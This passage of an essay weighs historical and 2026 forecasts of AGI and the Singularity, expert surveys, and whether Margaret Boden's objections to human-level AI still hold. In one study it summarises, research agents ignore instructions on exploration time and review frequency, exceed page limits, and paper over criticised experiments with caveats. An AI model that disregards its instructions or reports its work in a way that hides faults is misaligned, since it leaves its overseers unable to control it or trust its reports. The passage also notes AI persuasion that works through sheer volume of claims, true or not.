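Fisher and Severini recount that Henry Adams extended a law of coal output to human thought and expected thought to reach its limit by 2025 at the latest. Coal output had doubled at regular intervals, but Adams had no measurements of thought, so he took the growth of coal output as evidence about the growth of thought.

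Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they could not. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also forecast in 1958 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A believer can hope that Simon's larger forecast will also come true late. If it too takes 3.9 times as long as he expected, machines will be able to do all human work by about 2043, though a single chess forecast is weak support for that date.

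In 1993 Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the first date, and the second has not yet passed. If "surprised" means a 10 percent chance on each side, the other 80 percent can be spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. The last four years then account for about 12 percentage points, and "later or never" for 10. If 2026 ends without superhuman intelligence, someone who started with those odds should give it a 55 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Vinge's forecast is bolder than Kurzweil's, since Kurzweil expects only AGI by then.

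### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has published far more checkable predictions than most believers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. He later judged 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 correct, or 127 of 147 in another count. Outside assessors gave him lower marks. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, which compiles several assessments, he can't claim accuracy above 50 percent, and the harshest assessors judged 30 percent of the predictions true and 57 percent false. The article still calls him an acceptable forecaster, because these were not yes-or-no questions, so guesswork would have scored well below 30 percent.

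Thirty-four volunteers rated 105 separate statements from Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecidable, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. This is much worse than his record for 2009, as we would expect if errors increase the further ahead a prediction looks.

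The scores depend on the marking rules. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told its volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. The statement with the best average mark was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Five statements, mostly about virtual reality, such as telephone calls with convincing three-dimensional images, were rejected by every volunteer who marked them. Two others, that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely, were false in 2019 but arguably true a year later because of the pandemic. The technology already existed, but most people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

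Many of these predictions are about headsets, telephones and classrooms, so they are little direct evidence about AGI, but they do suggest that Kurzweil expects things too early. If everything takes twice as long as he said in his 2005 book, AGI will arrive in 2053 and the Singularity in 2085, both still in this century. This correction is generous to him, because it treats every false prediction as merely late, and some may never come true.

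### Claims that it could not be done

The best-known failed prediction by a doubter is Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was irritated. By his own account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a street. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, those two can split two more atoms, then four, and so on. He applied for a patent in 1934. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago, which included Szilard, started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

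Rutherford was right about the method he knew. Physicists fired particles at nuclei and nearly all of them missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. He was wrong to rule out methods that nobody had thought of yet. Believers like the story because the refutation came so quickly, but in 1933 Szilard had only an idea. He didn't know which element would work until other scientists discovered the fission of uranium five years later, and the reactor took four more years.

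AI has its own examples, many of them about games. Hubert Dreyfus doubted in 1965 that computers would play chess well, and in 1967 he lost to a program called Mac Hack. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. He was proved wrong in 1997, when Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In January 1988 a journalist had asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". The program Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen that November. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

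In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a driver's left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with only occasional human control.

These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who says a machine will never do some particular thing. They are weaker evidence that AGI is near, because each of these systems was specialized. Hofstadter's case is the clearest, since he thought champion-level chess required general intelligence, and it didn't. A skeptic can fairly conclude that mastering a hard task is less progress toward general intelligence than people expect.

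Some skeptical predictions have also been right. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the strongest program of the time, and didn't lose a match to a computer until 1989.

Michie's colleagues were on the whole as cautious as Levy. In 1972 Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the answers: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. The paper prints these as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Either way, 71 percent of the answers were fifty years or more. The fifty years ended in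 2022, so the doubters were closer to right.

### Armstrong and Sotala's list

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to avoid picking examples to suit an argument by studying a large collection of predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities.

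Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year the predictor gave a 50 percent chance. Some statements required judgement. For example, "within thirty years", said in 1970, means 2000 if read as a deadline but 1985 if read as a range.

The AGI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analyzed disagreed widely, often by fifty years. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, which appeared in 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years off is attractive because it is close enough to make the work seem important and too far away for anyone to check during the predictor's present job. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage. They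 had expected this because experts do well at tasks with quick, repeated feedback, and AGI forecasters have had none.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data don't fit the theory, as only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, had made this kind of complaint in *In the Year 9595* (Scientific American, January 2012), where he wished that a futurist would for once name the year 2525 or 7510. His own forecast, that AI matching human intelligence is centuries away, is still unresolved.

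Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, and 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. An expert who gave reasons for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups.

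When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictors' actual field, the groups no longer looked alike.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who work on AGI expect it soonest. They may know something that others don't, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought AGI was close. The table isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and some of its groups are very small.

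Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction but said the paper's broader conclusion still held, because experts contradicted one another and many of their predictions had failed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough clean-up, which removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and surveys that had been counted as single predictions. It also added a few missing predictions. These changes shortened the list from 95 entries to 65, but the median date under Armstrong's method stayed at 2030.

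### What such lists leave out

People who choose to make public predictions about AI tend to expect it sooner than those who don't. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though in about half the cases there was little difference. The bias seems to have been larger in the early years. All six public predictions on the list from before 1980 were for less than thirty years ahead, the median for the whole list. If each prediction had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6 percent of the time. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that a larger early survey shows no such optimism. The famous forecasts of the 1960s are therefore a poor sample of what the field believed.

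People also remember skeptics' striking mistakes more than their correct predictions. Suppose that 1,000 experts say a technology is more than twenty years away, and 950 of them are right. A book of famous blunders might quote 20 of the 50 who were wrong and none of the others, even though 95 percent of the experts were right. Few people would quote a correct prediction from 1965 that machines would not be able to do all human work by 1985.

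Until AGI arrives, every forecast of it whose date has passed must be wrong. Events can refute a claim that machines will never do something, but they can't confirm it. A list of settled predictions of either kind would therefore contain only failures, however good the forecasters were. The number of failures shows that people on both sides have been overconfident, but it can't show which side is right about AGI.

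### How many experts say "never"

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also reach people who would not have volunteered a prediction. A few have offered "never" as an answer, including a poll at AI@50, the 2006 conference marking the Dartmouth workshop's fiftieth anniversary. Müller and Bostrom report its results and those of their own 2012–2013 survey. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence, in the survey that BioEdge described. A more recent media poll, by Cybernews, appears in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report.

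| Poll | What it asked about | Answers | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Year when human-level AI has a 10% chance of existing | 170 | 1.2% |
| | Year when it has a 50% chance | | 4.1% |
| | Year when it has a 90% chance | | 16.5% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Superintelligence | 80 | 25% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | AGI | 103 | 3.9% |

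The surveys asked different questions, so their results don't show a steady decline in doubt. "Every aspect of human intelligence" might include feelings or consciousness. AI@50 also asked when we would understand the brain's architecture well enough for machines to simulate human thought, and the share who said "never" was lower, at 14 percent. Müller and Bostrom asked only about a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

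Their three figures also mean different things. Someone who answers "never" to the 90 percent question may still think that AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving eventually. Only the 1.2 percent who chose "never" for a 10 percent chance come close to saying that it will not happen. Even these numbers are shaky, since 17.8 percent of the same respondents agreed in an earlier question that no method would ever contribute to such a machine.

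Etzioni asked AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence. Nobody chose "in the next ten years", 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose "never". He combined the last two groups as evidence that superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon. But "more than 25 years" covers 2042 as well as 3000. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited AI researchers gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI and an even chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. Most people with those views would also have chosen "more than 25 years", so the two polls conflict much less than their headlines suggest.

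### The current dates

The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts and defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median year by which researchers gave this an even chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the latest round, published in September 2026, it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The researchers had answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication.

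Over eight years, the expected wait for AI fell from 45 years to 18, which moved the predicted date 19 years earlier. This doesn't fit the joke that AI is always twenty years away, which implies that the date keeps moving later. But the new wait does fall within 16 to 25 years, the range that Armstrong and Sotala found popular among predictions.

In the same survey, the median forecast for when machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes another effect of wording. Some respondents named the year when the chance reaches a given percentage, and others gave the chance for a given year. The second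 version tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations from an earlier round and recommends a range instead of a single year, with a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

Who responds can also bias a survey. For the latest round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10 percent) and analysed 1,580 of them. Suppose that half of all AI researchers are doubters, and that 5 percent of the doubters reply compared with 15 percent of the rest. The overall response rate would be 10 percent, but doubters would make up only a quarter of the sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits the organisers could check, but not about opinions,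 which they could not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many optimists about the field. On the other hand, the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

Müller and Bostrom's sample was more lopsided. They organised or hosted the conferences that supplied two of their four groups. Of the people from the AGI conferences, 65 percent replied, making up 72 of the 170 responses, while only 10 percent of the Greek AI association replied.

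The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April–May survey of a standing panel. It counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

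The 2050 date is easy to quote without its condition, which is that AGI arrives this century. With an 80 percent chance of that, an even chance of arrival by 2050 if AGI does arrive this century is a 40 percent chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. The remaining 20 percent covers every date after 2100 as well as "never". The experts were also forecasting what the panel will say, which could differ from the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded an earlier result that it had presented as a plain probability, after criticism on an online forum that hosted its *Introducing LEAP*.

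Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, expect AGI much sooner. In late July 2026, their combined forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Each question is settled when a system passes a particular set of tests, which is a lower bar than outperforming leading professionals in every office job. Forecasters also choose which questions to answer, so people who find AGI exciting are probably over-represented.

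Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the expected increase had already happened. This suggests that the experts were too cautious about the next few months, but it is weaker evidence about 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

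### From AGI to a Singularity

None of these dates is for the Singularity itself. Müller and Bostrom came closest by asking how soon human-level AI would lead to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance within two years and 75 percent within thirty. Among the most-cited researchers, the figures were 5 and 50 percent. These researchers therefore thought a rapid explosion unlikely even if human-level AI arrived. The question did not specify whether superintelligence would come from machines improving themselves or from people improving them.

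In the Cybernews poll, 26.2 percent of respondents said that AI can already help create better versions of itself, which can continue the process with little human involvement. Only 5.9 percent thought that artificial superintelligence already exists. Most of the first group must therefore believe that this self-improvement has started but has not yet produced a superintelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how large AI's effects would be, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of human beings. On average, experts gave AI an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent.

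## Whether the limits of AI that skeptics cited still hold

Boden put no date on her forecast, but her evidence for it dates from 2016. She said AI was a collection of narrow systems without a human sense of relevance or much emotional skill. She thought human-level AI would need a complete theory of psychology, even if it were built by copying brains, and that it would cost too much. Ten years later, we can check most of these claims against current systems.

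### One system for many tasks

Boden told Oxford University Press in 2016 that AI often did far better than unaided people, but only at highly specialist tasks. AlphaGo could beat a champion at Go but could not hold a conversation about the game. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, writes prose and software, does research-level mathematics and plays games it has never seen.

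The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation. They are abstract, turn-based puzzles without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out how things behave, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard setup and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter setup. In the Standard setup, every model gets the same plain interface and keeps only the notes it chooses to save. In the Provider Adapter setup, Astra also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it can condense a long session instead of losing the beginning.

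The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 percent in the Standard setup, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its reporters had wrongly compared this figure with Astra's 99.9. The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since a person also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. Astra scored 96.7 percent in that setup even with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so memory made more difference than extra thinking time.

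ARC Prize had expected people to keep one advantage over AI, the ability to learn a game in fewer actions. To set a baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and counted their actions. On 96 percent of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. But the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

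AI scores have also jumped in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems, written by professional mathematicians, that can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which tested GPT-5 Pro, reported a record of 13 percent. OpenAI now claims 98 percent for Astra. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra has also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI considers the test saturated.

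There are two reasons for caution about these scores. Epoch AI found errors in its test and, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), corrected 12 problems and deleted 7, so older and newer scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and, in the older version, had 28 of the 48 test problems and their solutions, which could have inflated its models' scores. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those Epoch AI had kept back. This is some reassurance, because cheating would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI had.

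Unsolved problems are harder for AI systems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems 68 open conjectures from a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. The systems had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. One system, Astra, settled two of the 68 (3 percent), and the other four settled none.

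OpenAI has since reported far more from an unreleased model. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published 722 manuscripts in October 2026. It soon withdrew three, none of which had a Lean proof. If each manuscript settles one problem, the model failed on more than four-fifths of the problems. That would still be an extraordinary record on open problems, but outside mathematicians have had only days to examine the proofs that Lean has not checked.

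Today's systems are also uneven, but only in degree. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's capabilities index but 164 for software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. These systems do both jobs well, whereas in 2016 a program that was excellent at one could not do the other at all. Boden's description of AI as many narrow intelligences is therefore out of date.

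### A sense of relevance

Boden doubted that any system could see what was special about David Beckham's goal from his own half. Chatbots now explain it easily, but they have learned from the thousands of people who have written about it, so a fair test would use a match that nobody had described. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to that, since nobody tells the player which shapes on the screen matter. Astra reduced each scene to a few lines of shorthand about where things were, how they affected one another and what to do next.

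Those games have a definite goal for the player to find. In research, people also have to judge whether a result is worth having, and AI has done much worse at that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, web access, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

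The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had asked eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The research itself was poor. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

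The agents' mistakes suggest that they lacked the sense of relevance Boden described as missing in AI. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and those reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human reviewers later thought most damaging. But the reviews mixed these with many minor faults, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. When a review criticized the basis of an experiment, the agents usually added a caveat to the text and left the experiment unchanged.

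Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the work. The reviewers had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer, and a capable graduate student might have failed in six days too. Lack of money doesn't explain the failure, because both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same faults. They published before Astra came out, so this limit may already be weaker. It matters for the Singularity because a machine that designs better machines has to do open-ended research, and an agent that can run every experiment but can't choose between them still needs people to make that choice.

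### Social and emotional skill

In 2016, Boden's best example of a computer model of emotion was a simulated nursemaid. In 2026, the best evidence on AI's social skill comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 19,000 conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

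In another experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers each sought donations for Save the Children from participants, who could give any part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with a fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and a conversation with the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The people who talked to the AI also rated it as more empathetic than the fundraisers.

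It is less clear how much social skill this took. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. The AI therefore seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, true or not, and less by understanding its listeners. But even with these limits, it tied with some of the best debaters in the world, which no program could do in 2016.

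These conversations were short text exchanges between strangers, so they show little about reading facial expressions or maintaining friendships. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Another test, based on Boden's nursemaid example, is how well a system divides its time between competing goals. The research agents were bad at this. One set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on a method after five. Both ignored instructions about how long to explore and how often to ask for reviews, and both wrote papers over the page limit.

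### Physical skill

Boden's list of the abilities that AI pioneers had wanted to combine in one system ended with motor control, and none of the tests so far involves a body. Some indirect evidence comes from a laboratory where people did the handwork and AI gave advice. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks typical of work with viruses, such as growing cells. Half could use only the Internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI systems of the time.

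Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got a little further on average. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices gained much more from AI on tasks done on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent.

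The contrast gives Boden limited support, because it suggests that good answers about a physical skill don't replace the skill. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to rule out even a doubling of the success rate, and the trial used AI systems from mid-2025. It also measured how well people work with advice from a machine, and a machine that did the physical work itself might do better or worse.

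### What LeCun and Marcus object to now

Some critics who have watched this progress still think the present kind of AI will not reach human level. One is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

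One of his arguments concerns reliability. A language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Suppose that every token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and that the model never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens almost never is.

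LeCun's argument depends on the model never recovering from an error, and systems that can check their work do recover. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI claims solution to “Millennium Prize Math Problem” in just 88 hours*, up to 10,000 agents used about 130 billion tokens on it, or at least 13 million per agent on average. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of being a fatal error, an agent that never recovered would have had about one chance in 440,000 of getting through 13 million tokens. Lean rejects a faulty proof, so an agent can discard it and try again. LeCun's argument is stronger for work that nothing can check automatically, which is the kind the research agents failed at.

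LeCun's other argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through her eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as a large language model is trained on, and the child has learned how objects fall, break and block one another from view. But people who are blind from birth learn these things too, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most. LeCun may still be right that a system needs to act in the world to understand it, and playing a game on a screen involves only a small part of the world.

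Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and badly on others. He thinks they need help from symbolic methods, such as explicit rules and formal logic. In September he disputed the claim that Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Astra's score on unfamiliar games counts against his first claim. His second claim has held up better, since OpenAI's mathematical agents rely on Lean, a symbolic method. Marcus can also point out that Astra wrote down the rules of the games in a symbolic shorthand. But Astra invented that shorthand itself, which suggests that a neural network can produce some of the symbolic tools he expected engineers to add.

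Both men think AGI needs different methods, which would make it arrive later than believers in the present methods expect. But neither claims that people won't find those methods, so their arguments don't lead to Boden's conclusion.

### A theory of the mind or a copy of the brain

Boden's claim that human-level AI requires a complete theory of human psychology is hard to test. Only a human-level AI built without such a theory would refute it, and none exists. But developments since 2016 make the claim less plausible. Psychologists still have no complete theory of how people explore, argue or do mathematics, yet engineers have built systems that do all three well. As Aaronson pointed out in 2023, they did it by training large networks without fully understanding the result. The mathematician Terence Tao complains of something similar in The Tribune's report. He says that AI can now answer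 questions without anybody gaining much from the answers, and compares this to a machine that lifts weights for you at the gym. Nobody knows how far this approach can go, and Boden may still be right that the remaining progress to human-level AI requires a complete theory.

Believers who expected to avoid psychology by copying a brain have also made some progress. Boden cited the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram had not explained its behavior. In 2024 a Chinese team published a model that connects a simulated worm brain to a simulated body. The simulated worm crawls towards food, though a real worm does much more. The same year, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

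Philip Shiu and colleagues then turned the fly map into a working model. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical rule and otherwise used only the map and an estimate of which connections excite and which inhibit. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions. This counts against Boden, because it shows that researchers can learn a good deal about function from a map before anyone has a full theory. But the model covers only a few reflexes, such as feeding and grooming, and it doesn't learn.

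A human brain is also much larger. The number of neurons in the biggest complete map rose from 302 in 1986 to about 139,000 in 2024, doubling every 4.3 years on average. At that pace, a map of all 86 billion human neurons would be finished around 2107. This estimate rests on only two data points, and mapping has recently become much faster, so the date could easily be decades too late. But emulation does not look like a shortcut to AGI, and progress in other kinds of AI has made it less important to the believers' case.

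### The money

Boden was wrong about funding. According to a 2026 count by Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year, 77 percent more than in 2025 and more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo program. This spending includes the computing power that AGI research uses, although not all of it is for AI, and most of the AI spending pays for data centers that serve customers.

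Companies have found that one general model can draft contracts, write software and answer customers' questions, so commercial motives now favour general AI. She expected them to work against it, and seems to have assumed that anyone who wanted useful results would pay for specialised programs.

Boden's argument depended on the money never appearing. It has appeared, but cost could still become an obstacle. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the company's work on Navier–Stokes and other problems "a very expensive process". The agents used about 300 billion tokens in all, which would cost $3 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. That is cheap for a famous theorem but expensive for everyday research. Spending could also fall as quickly as it rose if investors don't get the return they expect.

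### Which of Boden's premises survive

| What Boden said in or around 2016 | How it stands in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is a collection of narrow specialists | Failed, though general systems are still uneven |
| AI lacks a human sense of relevance | Failed for tasks with a definite goal; stands for open-ended research |
| AI has little social or emotional skill | Failed for persuasion by text; not yet settled for the rest |
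| No system combines thought with motor control across the board | Stands, though the evidence is indirect |
| Human-level AI needs a complete theory of psychology | Cannot yet be judged, but less plausible than it was |
| Copying a brain will not avoid the need for theory | Weakened by the work on flies; cannot yet be judged for people |
| The project is too expensive | Failed as a forecast about funding |

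Boden argued for the skeptics that AI was nowhere near general intelligence. Several of her reasons no longer hold, which weakens her case but doesn't show that the believers are right. Suppose AGI requires overcoming five independent obstacles, each with an even chance of being overcome by 2100. The chance of overcoming all five by then is about 3 percent. If two are overcome early and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 12.5 percent, which is four times as high but still low.

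The real obstacles are not independent, so the rise should probably be larger. Whatever removed the first two, such as more computing power, may remove others. A believer can fairly say that the skeptics' list has been getting shorter for ten years. A skeptic can answer that the easiest items go first, and that people keep finding missing abilities, such as judgement about research, that nobody thought to list until machines could do all the surrounding tasks.

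## Why the two camps persist

Boden's list of abilities that machines lack has been shrinking for ten years, yet the two camps remain. Fisher and Severini think the two sides disagree mainly about history and how technology changes, and much less about the machines themselves, so new results from the machines don't settle the dispute.

Believers have been called "transformationalists", people who think that AI could soon reach AGI and transform society. The term is broader than Boden's because it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Strong transformationalists are certain that this transformation will happen. Vinge and Kurzweil are the founding examples, and Sam Altman joined them in 2021 when he called the coming future "unstoppable". Weak transformationalists, such as Nick Bostrom, call the transformation likely.

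The skeptics are a looser group, united only by disbelief. Weak skeptics, such as Theodore Modis, also make long-range forecasts but use different curves. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

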